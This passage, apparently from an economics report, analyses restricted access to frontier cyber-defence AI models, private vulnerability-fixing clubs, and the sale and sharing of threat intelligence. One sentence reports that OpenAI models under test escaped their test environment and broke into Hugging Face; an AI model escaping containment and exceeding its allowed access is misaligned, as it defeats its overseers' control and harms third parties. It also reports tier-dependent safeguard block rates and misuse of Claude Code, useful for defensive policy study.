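The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to make manufacturers take more responsibility for open-source code. Its requirement to report vulnerabilities took effect on September 11, 2026 (TNW, 2026). From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. It will also have to list the product's components, but the list need only include those the product uses directly. A tool like XZ Utils, which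 usually reaches a product inside another component, could still be missing from the list.

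## What happens when selected firms get defensive AI or patches first?

When an open-source project releases a patch, anyone can install it. But in 2026, some AI developers began limiting their best flaw-finding models to organizations they had vetted, and some software suppliers began giving fixes to their own members or customers before the public. These companies turned defenses that far more people could have shared into club goods.

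### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to everyone, so it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organizations access. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for all of them. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

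In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of Anthropic's other models. OpenAI started its equivalent, Daybreak, in June. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Trusted Access for Cyber is the part of Daybreak that governs who may use its models and for what. Daybreak has had two tiers since August.

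| Tier | Who can join | What members may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Investigate incidents, analyze malicious software, check whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only | Also simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government, including all earlier Glasswing members | Also test power grids, flight systems and other systems where a mistake could cost lives |
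| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Use general-purpose models for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved users with more specialized work | Use models trained for security, which will also write exploits (working attacks on a flaw) |

Both companies watch what members do. Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. OpenAI verifies identities and asks for legal attestations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that individual members have needed a hardware security key since September 1.

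The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. For users without membership, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access the model completed 4, and under Red Team Access it completed 34. OpenAI ran a different test, which consisted of requests for advanced attack techniques. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model completed 1.5 percent of these requests for the public and 2 percent for Blue members, while the security model completed 95 percent.

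These tests measure attack, which the defensive tiers are supposed to limit, so they are weak evidence of how useful those tiers are for reading code or sorting alerts. But defenders sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

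By late November both programs were much larger than Glasswing had been in April. Members of any Anthropic tier could apply to use Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists at prices from $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of the April prices. So the main barrier to access is vetting, not price. OpenAI said thousands of security professionals took part in Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertised $1 billion in credits for defenders. OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers on November 5.

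OpenAI also lets approved security companies, including Cloudflare, Cisco and Sophos, build its models into their products. A small firm that wouldn't pass the vetting, or wouldn't think to apply, can benefit by buying one of those products.

### Shutting people out of a tool is not the same as shutting them out of a repair

If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and then patches it, every Windows user can install the patch, including users in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The model is a club good, but in this case much of the benefit reaches people who can't use it. If JPMorganChase uses the same model on software that only its own staff run, most of the benefit stays with the bank and its customers.

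Anthropic's preference for organizations that many others depend on therefore makes economic sense. As long as the company can vet and supply only a few members, it does more good by choosing those whose repairs protect other people.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source code through October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. By October, members and projects had released over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The figures cover only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. One patch can fix several flaws, so the gap between flaws and patches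 is probably smaller than it looks. We can't tell from these figures how many flaws the members would have found without Mythos.

### Comparing members with firms that could not join

Mosk (2026) tried to answer that question in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing 13 members (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. He counted the vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in each firm's products in the six months before the launch and the six months after (October 2025 to September 2026). None of the Chinese firms could have joined, because Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership since September 2025.

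The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Lasting differences between the groups, such as the larger size of the American firms, therefore cancel out. The method relies on the assumption that without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown by the same percentage.

Mosk estimates that access raised members' disclosures by about 120 percent, or about 36 more flaws a month per firm. The average member disclosed 29 a month before the launch. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Members also disclosed more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, which suggests that the model did more than speed up searches that software already did well.

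Several checks support the result. Mosk found no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, and dropping any single member changed the estimate only modestly. When he used only the 27 best-known Chinese firms, the increase was still about 90 percent. Members' own teams went from publishing about 4 flaws per firm each month to publishing 32. The typical time between reserving a catalog number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports.

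Mosk found a smaller effect, an increase of about 40 percent, when comparing the members with firms more like them: 26 large non-Chinese firms, including banks, chip makers and security companies. The increase was significant only at the 10 percent level by the ordinary statistical test, although a test designed for small groups gave stronger support. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, so it misses the summer, when the effect seems to have grown. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40-odd unnamed organizations that had access from the start, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. But 40 percent may be a more accurate estimate of what Mythos added, because these firms, unlike the Chinese ones, could buy other strong American models.

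### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4 percent of members' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

Most of this fall comes from firms disclosing more flaws. If a firm goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,200, and attackers use 14 in both cases, the share used drops from 1.4 to 0.6 percent without any reduction in attacks. Mosk reaches the same conclusion by counting exploited flaws. Both before and after the launch, the members' combined disclosures each month included about 6.5 flaws that attackers used within three months of publication. He calls the evidence of a lower exploited share suggestive, and the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

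The finding is still useful because publishing a flaw can inform attackers. More than doubling the number of disclosures might have led to many more attacks, but Mosk finds no sign that it did. Members removed flaws that attackers weren't yet using, and we don't know how many of those flaws attackers would have found later. Any benefit from removing them early should take time to appear, since attackers had probably prepared most of the summer's attacks before April.

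The count of disclosures also doesn't show how many flaws remain in the software or how many users have installed the fixes. A firm could double its disclosures and still have most of its flaws left, and a vendor's fix protects only users who install it. A Red Hat vice president estimates, in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, that Fortune 500 companies need more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability.

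Mosk found no sign that vendors had slowed in fixing flaws that outsiders reported. But he can observe only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. The increase he measures is roughly 470 flaws a month across the 13 firms, while Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about the first month. Some of those were probably in internal systems that never appear in a public catalog, and others may still be unfixed.

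### Where the outside researchers went

Large software companies also pay bounties to outside researchers. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers and teams, none of whom had Mythos. Those who had worked only on members' code in 2024 reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They seem to have moved to code where they weren't competing with the owner's AI.

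This shift of people who report flaws benefits firms outside the club, which is unusual, since in other cases better protection at one firm sends attackers to its neighbors. The numbers are modest, though: if we apply Mosk's percentages to the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on members' code, they reported roughly 40 fewer flaws a month there and 30 more elsewhere. Those 30 were spread over thousands of companies, while 13 members disclosed 470 more. Some of the decline in reports on members' code may also be part of a drift that began in 2025.

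### Getting the repair early

Companies with a powerful model soon found more flaws in open-source code than they could handle. Red Hat's vice president describes two bad options for such a company. It can repair a flaw for itself, but then it must pay the whole cost and carry the fix into every later version of its software. Or it can report the flaw to the project and risk revealing that its own systems are vulnerable. Several groups now offer a third option, shared services that repair the flaws companies report to them.

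Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, began after BNY and JPMorganChase told Chainguard that they had found more open-source flaws than they could fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine, members pool what they find, and Chainguard patches the flaws privately. It then rebuilds the affected programs as hardened versions that members can install before the flaws are disclosed. Members that run networks, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, also block attacks on the flaws before disclosure, which may protect customers who are not members. Afterwards, Athena reports the flaws to the original projects. By late June, it had handled more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). By early July, it counted 40,000 vulnerabilities.

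Lightwell is a subscription service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. In May, the companies announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for it. Its eleven early adopters are all financial companies, including Visa and Goldman Sachs. Premier customers report a flaw in the exact version of a program they run, and Red Hat sends back a repaired copy. Premier was open only to founding partners until around October. Lightwell Network, which is cheaper to join, supplies a continuous stream of checked software. IBM offers it free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nonprofits and think tanks.

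The Linux Foundation's Akrites starts from the original projects. It plans a shared vulnerability response team and a standard, confidential disclosure process, and it is also meant to collect findings from Red Hat and Chainguard. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS.

| | Who gets a repair early | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Athena | Members, as private builds before disclosure | The repair, once the project has it and releases it |
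| Lightwell | Subscribers, plus universities and nonprofits with free access to Network | The same repair, if the project accepts Red Hat's patch |
| Akrites | The original project, in confidence | The repair, when the project releases it |

Akrites produces something close to a public good after a short period of secrecy. Lightwell sells a private service (repairing one customer's version and taking responsibility for it) and offers the general repair to everyone. If a project declines the patch, Red Hat keeps maintaining the patch for its customers only, so it remains a club good. Athena's early builds are the clearest case of a public good deliberately withheld for a time.

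Banks appear in almost all of these schemes. They also have their own, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), which a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector set up in June. We would expect this if the firms with the most to lose pay first. But joining one club can also depend on belonging to another. To use Lightwell Premier, a customer needs access to a model like Mythos and a set of reports ready to submit, so a company that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned down could not easily join.

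### The case for keeping outsiders out

Restricting a patch to firms that pay for it can fund repairs that nobody would otherwise make. The forty firms that shared a library could not fund its repair when the fix was free to all, but twenty of them would have bought the fix. Volunteers with long backlogs may also benefit, because Red Hat's paid engineers will argue for a patch and help the project accept it.

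Secrecy also gives members time to install the repair before the flaw becomes public. Once it is public, attacks on it can increase by several orders of magnitude, according to research that Mosk cites. Members that have installed the repair by then are safe from those attacks.

Differential access to AI models means giving defenders stronger tools than attackers can get. A developer can promote a low-risk tool to everyone, offer a riskier one to users whose identity it has checked, or limit the most dangerous to a chosen few. Glasswing began near the strict end of this range, and Anthropic moved toward the middle in October. Developers have some reason for caution. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models with fewer restrictions when they escaped from their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

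Proponents of differential access would favor not only the largest companies but also organizations, such as hospitals, that lack skilled staff and whose failure would hurt many people. Such an organization may gain more from having a trusted company test its systems with the model than from getting the model itself. Proponents also think that refusing access can be unsafe. Attackers can steal a model or use a slightly weaker one that anybody can download, while defenders who follow the rules go without.

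### The case against

While Athena's members run the hardened version of a program, everyone else runs the vulnerable one, and making them wait saves no money. The harm is greatest if attackers already know about the flaw. The case against making others wait is a little weaker for AI models, because each new user needs computing power and each applicant takes time to vet, although users pay for the computing.

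A repair may also not stay secret. Anyone who obtains a member's private build can compare it with the public code, and the Spring4Shell case showed that installing a patch can be enough to reveal a flaw. If each member has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance that at least one leaks it is 11 percent with 24 members and 63 percent with 200. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, which is more likely if they use similar AI tools.

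The provider decides who gets protection, for reasons that others may not share. Anthropic's choice of partners gave the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks a tool that at least some of their competitors lacked. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese and Russian companies, including makers of routers and cameras used in other countries. Mosk compares this to an export control set by a private company.

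Governments can also change the membership. After Anthropic released Mythos 5, the US government used export-control rules to order it to suspend all access. Anthropic later restored access for some US organizations with the government's approval. During the suspension, a member that relied on the model for its security work would have had to do without it.

A provider can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the tool closed but giving away the results. OpenAI spent $1.2 million using GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel and prepare patches for 948 potential problems, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report. That is about $1,270 per problem. Any Linux user can have the repairs without qualifying for access to the model.

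### How long should outsiders wait?

The delay can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a club gives its members a repair today and publishes it *T* days later. Each day before publication, there is a chance *h* that attackers find the flaw themselves or that somebody leaks it. Otherwise, they learn of it on publication. A firm is in danger from when attackers learn of the flaw until it installs the repair. Let installation take 40 days on average, so a share e^(−T/40) of members still lack the repair after *T* days. Members account for a share *m* of everything at risk.

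One more day of waiting helps members who haven't yet installed the repair, provided attackers are still unaware of the flaw. It hurts outsiders if attackers already know. The total danger is smallest when these balance:

m × e^(−T/40) × e^(−hT) = (1 − m) × (1 − e^(−hT))

The left side is the gain to members from another day of delay, and the right side is the loss to outsiders. The table gives the best delay in days.

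| Daily chance that attackers learn of the flaw | Members are 10% of what is at risk | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 58 | 93 |
| 1% | 9 | 16 | 35 |
| 5% | 2 | 4 | 11 |

No one knows the real daily chance that attackers will learn of a flaw before it is published, and it surely varies from flaw to flaw. The convention of publishing about 45 days after a patch looks reasonable for a small club only if attackers are very unlikely to find the flaw first. If Linus Torvalds is right that a bug one person finds with AI has probably been found by others too, a delay of days makes more sense than one of weeks. A larger club doesn't necessarily justify a longer delay. If expanding the club from 10 to 20 percent of what is at risk raises the daily chance of a leak from 1 to 5 percent, the best delay falls from nine days to four.

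In this model the members never gain from publishing, because another day of secrecy can only help them. In practice they have some reason to publish, since maintaining a private version of a program costs money. But they would probably still wait too long, so it seems better for somebody who also answers to outsiders to set the publication date. The process Akrites is developing could do this if Athena and Lightwell agreed to follow it.

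A delay short enough to keep the danger low may be too short to raise the money for a repair. For the twenty firms that would gain 8 each from the library repair, a head start would have to be worth 5 to each firm for subscriptions to cover the cost of 100. Nine days might be worth that much if most attacks came right after publication. If the danger were spread evenly over two years, the firms would need a head start of 15 months. A club that couldn't raise enough from a short delay would do better to publish the general fix quickly and charge for something outsiders don't need, as Lightwell does when it repairs a customer's old version of a program.

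Providers have less control over how long the head start lasts for AI models, because it ends when attackers get a comparable model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Mosk cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models performed similarly on cyber tasks to American models released four to seven months earlier. Once attackers have a comparable model, continuing to restrict defenders' access would protect nobody.

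The value of the head start depends on how many flaws people repair before it ends. At the patch rate of the first six months, and assuming each patch fixes one serious flaw, repairing all 33,000 serious flaws would take about 21 months. This crude estimate suggests using the head start mainly to repair flaws that members have already found. It is also a reason to admit more defenders early. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

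## Why is some threat intelligence sold and some given away?

Athena's members pool what they know about software flaws. Firms can also pool threat intelligence, which is what they know about the people who exploit those flaws. Threat intelligence is non-rival because copying it costs almost nothing, yet some of it sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars a year while some is free to anyone.

The term covers several products that differ in who can use them.

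| Kind | What it contains | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Traces that a computer can search for, such as the address of a criminal's server | Club good in a paid or members-only feed, public good on an open list |
| Reports | How a group of attackers works, whom it targets and how to stop it | Club good when sold, public good when published |
| Answers to questions | An analyst's advice on one customer's situation | Private good, because the analyst's time is rival |
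| Vulnerability registries | Known flaws in software, with agreed names and severity scores | Public good, though the work of analyzing each flaw is rival |
| Misuse reports | What an AI developer has seen attackers do with its models | Public good once published |

### When more readers make information less useful

An indicator works only while the attacker keeps using whatever it points to. A gang that finds its server on a list can rent another. According to *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), sellers usually vet their customers so that attackers can't subscribe to check whether anyone has noticed them.

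Suppose twenty banks know the address of a gang's server, and blocking it is worth 1 a day to each firm. If the banks keep the address to themselves, the gang uses the server for another 30 days, and the banks gain 20 × 30 = 600 in total. If they publish it, 1,000 firms block the server but the gang abandons it after two days, so the total gain is 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. Publishing does more than three times as much good, but each bank gains 2 instead of 30. The banks will therefore keep the address secret unless somebody pays or forces them to publish it.

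Secrecy can also be better for everyone taken together. If only 200 outsiders would act on a published address, the total gain would be 220 × 2 = 440, less than the 600 from keeping it secret. Replacing a server also costs the gang something, which favors publishing.

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the indicators defenders use to detect attacks by how much trouble their use causes attackers. Attackers can set up a new address in minutes, but they take much longer to change their habits, such as how they move through a network once inside. A report on methods should therefore keep more of its value after publication than a list of addresses.

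### What subscribers to commercial feeds get

The contracts that make commercial feeds excludable also kept researchers from studying them. Bouwman and colleagues gained access when one of them became an intern at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors. They examined 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 and compared some of the indicators with four free feeds. They also interviewed 14 professionals in the Netherlands and Japan who used paid intelligence.

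Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed an indicator, one typically did so more than a month after the other, though there were only 44 such cases. Fewer than 1 percent of the paid indicators appeared in any of the free feeds.

The small overlap might mean that the vendors watch different victims, which would be a reason to buy both feeds, or that both miss most of what attackers do. In a five-month sample from 2018, the second vendor listed 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3 percent of the second's. If the two find indicators independently, the second finds about 13 percent of all indicators, the first about 1.3 percent, and the two together about 14 percent. These estimates are too high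 if both vendors tend to notice the same conspicuous attacks, and too low if they specialize in different ones.

Leading vendors charged between $100,000 and $650,000 a year, while companies that mainly gather other people's data charged $30,000 to $100,000. A bank's analyst said that prices usually depended on the size of the customer, and another customer had negotiated a price down by a factor of ten. A vendor can offer such discounts because serving one more subscriber costs it little. Charging customers different prices also lets it serve some who would not pay the full price, as with the forty firms.

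Only three of the 14 buyers mentioned price when they discussed what made intelligence valuable, but all 14 mentioned context, meaning help in understanding an attack or alert. They preferred small, carefully chosen sets of indicators because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. One head of security operations said a paid source had "negative value" for this reason. Buyers worried much less about attacks the feeds missed.

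Subscribers are paying partly for a private good. Many contracts allowed the customer to ask the vendor's analysts about ten questions a year, and one customer had half of one analyst's working time. Even the shared reports save each customer's staff from sorting through raw data. This helps explain why companies pay for intelligence when free feeds contain far more indicators.

But buyers can't easily judge quality. Most of the 14 relied on their analysts' impressions, and Bouwman and colleagues suggest that even vendors may not know how well they track particular attackers. Companies may choose a well-known vendor because nobody will blame them for it.

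*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much security vendors pass on. The researchers wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and sent them to 30 vendors. Each program contacted a unique web address when run, so the researchers could follow both the program and the address between companies. Two-thirds of the vendors ran the programs, but only 17 percent shared what they extracted. Four vendors acted as hubs that enriched and redistributed much of the information.

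Extraction usually took seconds, but sharing often took hours or days. That delay meant it took up to 20 percent longer for somebody to block or suspend an address. Vendors also shared addresses far more often than they shared the programs themselves, which would have told other defenders more. The small overlap in the older study may therefore be partly because vendors chose not to share, as well as because they saw different attacks.

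### Why firms hold back what they know

Much of the information vendors and defenders want appears first in a victim's network. The victim has reason to keep quiet, because customers may leave if they learn of a breach, regulators or shareholders may sue, and sharing the information may save a competitor money.

In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose modeled two competing firms that each choose how much to spend on security technology and how much security information to share with the other. In the model, sharing helps prevent breaches, which makes customers more willing to buy, but the shared information may leak and harm the firm that revealed it. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and that sharing is more valuable to larger firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes.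 Sharing should therefore be most valuable in highly competitive industries.

Competitors may still not share without an agreement. Suppose each of two banks gains 5 a month when the other shares what it knows, and loses 3 a month by sharing its own information. If both share, each gains 2 a month overall. But each would gain more by receiving information and sharing none, so both may stay silent. An agreement to expel anyone who stops sharing can change this. A bank that stops saves 3 once, then loses 2 in every later month, so it does better to keep sharing if it expects the arrangement to last at least two more months.

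A legal duty to share threat intelligence may achieve less than it seems to. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models competing financial firms that each hold part of the evidence about risky customers. In its simulations, compulsory sharing without a reward for truthful reports was barely better than no sharing. The model concerns financial crime, but the same problem may apply to threat intelligence, because a firm can probably satisfy a crude reporting rule with data that is of little use to its rivals.

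Preparing the information also takes a lot of work. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who produce shared intelligence at five organizations. Seventeen had trouble keeping private information about their organization or its people out of what they shared. Thirteen had trouble separating the attacker's traces from ordinary computer activity. Most of the work was manual, and only three used large language models for it.

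Vasan and colleagues then tested three such models. Given records of 45 malicious programs, Claude Opus 4.8 found about a quarter of the indicators that human analysts had labeled (365 of 1,472) and added 105 false ones. A simple rule that listed every file or setting a program had created or changed found every indicator but added 2,115 false ones. The model therefore suits buyers who mainly want to avoid false alarms.

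The models were better at removing a victim's identity from a report. Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 identifying details that the researchers had planted, and only one other detail, when told to put privacy first. It missed eight when told to keep the report as useful as possible. An analyst still has to decide whether privacy or usefulness matters more, because an internal network address can both identify the victim and show other firms how the attacker got through. GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, missed three details under either instruction. A firm can run it on its own computers instead of sending the unedited report to another company.

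AI could therefore lower the cost of sharing without making it worthwhile. If it cut the cost of revealing information from 3 to 1 in the example of the two banks, each would still save 1 by staying silent. But suppose each bank also gains 2 when the other is safer, perhaps because fraud at one spreads to the other. Sharing would then have lost each bank 1 before AI, but would gain it 1 afterwards. AI helps most where firms already have some reason to warn one another.

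### A law that keeps expiring

A US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is meant to lower the risks of sharing threat information. It authorizes companies to share this information voluntarily with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The act limits their liability, exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and protects their legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which matters when the companies are competitors.

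This legal protection addresses an externality, since each firm bears the legal risk of sharing while others get much of the benefit. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes how hard it is to set the protection at the right level. Firms won't share if it is too narrow, and they may become careless with other people's data if it is too broad. The law also doesn't address the advantage a firm gives a rival by sharing.

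The law expired on September 30, 2025, during a federal budget dispute. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, when it lapsed again for several days. A retroactive extension signed on February 3 renewed it through September 30, 2026, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says such short renewals make it hard for companies to plan lawful sharing for the long term.

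Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that sharing continued during the first lapse, though companies had to reassess their legal risks. A permanent repeal could have a larger effect, because the lapse lasted only six weeks and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protection.

### Paying with money or with information

Clubs for sharing intelligence are older than the 2015 law. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries began to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), whose members warn one another and pay for a common staff. The centers can exclude nonmembers. FS-ISAC, which serves financial firms, bases its fees on each member's size.

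A bank's size roughly indicates how much it gains from membership. The forty firms had reason to understate that gain, but a bank can't easily hide its assets. Basing fees on assets therefore lets the center charge large banks more, keep membership affordable for small ones, and cover its costs.

Members seem to value these clubs for their speed. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that he quite often got information earlier from companies in his sector than from paid vendors. A bank's analyst said the shared information was lower in quality, because colleagues at other banks have little time to write it up. Sharing clubs and commercial vendors therefore don't fully replace each other.

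The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments. Federal funding long let towns, schools and public hospitals join for free. In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut the nonprofit's funding by about $10 million a year, and their agreement ended on September 30. MS-ISAC then began charging for membership.

MS-ISAC was thus a club good that the federal government gave away, and exclusion became possible as soon as the money stopped. Fees may keep the center going, but they probably exclude the places with the least money for security. They may also make it less useful to those who stay, because a town that leaves can no longer warn the others about an attack on its own network. If an extra member costs the center little and sometimes sees an attack first, letting that member join for free may be better for everyone.

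The Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit for security companies, requires its members to pay fees and regularly contribute a minimum amount of intelligence. The contribution rule addresses free riding, since a company that only receives intelligence loses its membership. The rule works because security companies always have something to contribute. A small hospital that rarely identifies an attacker could not meet it.

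A rule like this needs a measure of quality, because members could otherwise meet it with old or worthless data. The alliance scores what members submit. Volume alone would be a poor test. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) cites an analysis of about six million records that security providers shared in a standard format over nine years. Almost 38 percent were substantially redundant, even when they came from a single provider.

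Volunteers can also run a sharing community without fees or quotas, at least for a time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, thousands joined a coalition that published a blocklist of malicious websites. Bouwman and Le Pochat found in *Helping hands* that other security services already knew of 58.4 percent of the sites on the list, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers contributed the most new information where the threat was new and of interest to almost everybody. Like the private lightship at the Nore, the coalition is better evidence that people will start such a project than that they will keep it running.

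### What companies publish for nothing

Vendors publish a small share of their reports for free, usually without the indicators that subscribers receive. Giving these reports away is worthwhile because they attract customers to the vendors' paid services, which rivals can't copy.

These free samples may be quite useful. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 attacks on organizations such as power companies and hospitals between 2010 and 2024 with 12 serious vulnerabilities or warnings that no reported attack had followed. Public research by leading vendors contained information linked to 42 of the attacks and 4 of the other cases. Alerts from the US government's computer emergency team covered only 15 of the attacks, but none of the other cases. A defender would learn more about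 real attacks from these two sources together than from most of the free alternatives.

The figures probably overstate how good free sources are. The researchers included an attack only if some public source had carried related information by the day it happened, so attacks without public warning are missing. They also counted information published after the attacks, though the broad pattern held when they left it out.

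Free indicator feeds come from volunteers, security companies and public platforms, and they omit much that is already public. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that collects indicators from social media in several languages and compares them with six free feeds. Each feed lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 percent of the system's indicators. Of the 1,126 that appeared in the feeds, the system had found 18.7 percent first. The posts are public goods, but somebody has to pay for the work of finding and checking them. AI may reduce this cost more than it reduces the cost of learning what happened inside a victim's network.

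AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, which gives them information about attackers that no threat feed provides. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse of their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organizations. The report described how the group worked but gave no indicators that other defenders could load into their systems. Anthropic said it had also informed affected organizations and the authorities, so different audiences received different parts of what it knew.

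Such reports are public goods that a developer pays for itself. They may improve its reputation with customers and governments and discourage misuse. But the developer chooses what to publish, and it has reasons to leave out cases that reflect badly on its safeguards. Developers could also warn one another privately about attackers who move from one company's models to another's. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats the 2015 law's antitrust exemption as a model for such cooperation on safety.

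### Registries that depend on one government

The CVE program gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number, so that a vendor, a customer and a researcher know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under a contract with CISA. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects.

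A registry that numbers security flaws is useful because everybody uses the same numbers. A company could sell access to it, but charging would drive people away, so the registry is a good candidate for public funding. Rival registries are also less helpful than rival threat feeds, because several sets of numbers for the same flaws would cause confusion.

The risk for a privileged group, in Olson's sense, is that everyone loses the public good if the member paying for it stops. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the program would expire the next day. CISA then extended the contract for 11 months. Members of the program's board announced a foundation to make the program less dependent on a single government, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May. Defenders worldwide would have paid far more than the contract cost to keep the program running,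 but they had no arrangement for doing so.

The NVD has had a different problem, a backlog of unanalyzed flaws. NIST sharply reduced its analysis of new flaws in February 2024, and by May it had left about 93 percent of those added since February unanalyzed, according to the security company VulnCheck. NIST hired a contractor to help, but submissions rose 32 percent in 2024. AI that finds more flaws adds to NIST's backlog, as it does to maintainers'.

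Others partly filled the gap. CISA began to publish its own analysis of some flaws, and VulnCheck offered a free version of the database, which also drew attention to its paid services. Richer companies could also buy a commercial database. When a public good gets worse, richer users can often switch to a club good, and they then have less reason to push for the public one to be fixed.

Emeksiz and colleagues found that the NVD had entries linked to 11 of the 54 attacks and 11 of the 12 cases without a known attack. The NVD wasn't designed to warn of attacks, and it does so poorly. Defenders can use it to find what they may need to patch, and other sources to help decide what to patch first.

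### How much could pooled signals help?

Bono's model of an AI arms race gives reason to think that combining signals matters greatly. Its ratio *R* compares the effect of one more unit of AI effort by the attacker with that of one more unit by the defender, before either has invested. If *R* is 5, the attacker's extra unit raises the risk of a breach five times as much as the defender's lowers it. If *R* is below 1, the defender has the advantage.

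For an organization with a single point of attack, the ratio is α/(δs):

- α is how much the attacker's first unit of AI effort strengthens an attack.
- δ is how effective the defender's AI is before the attacker adapts to it.
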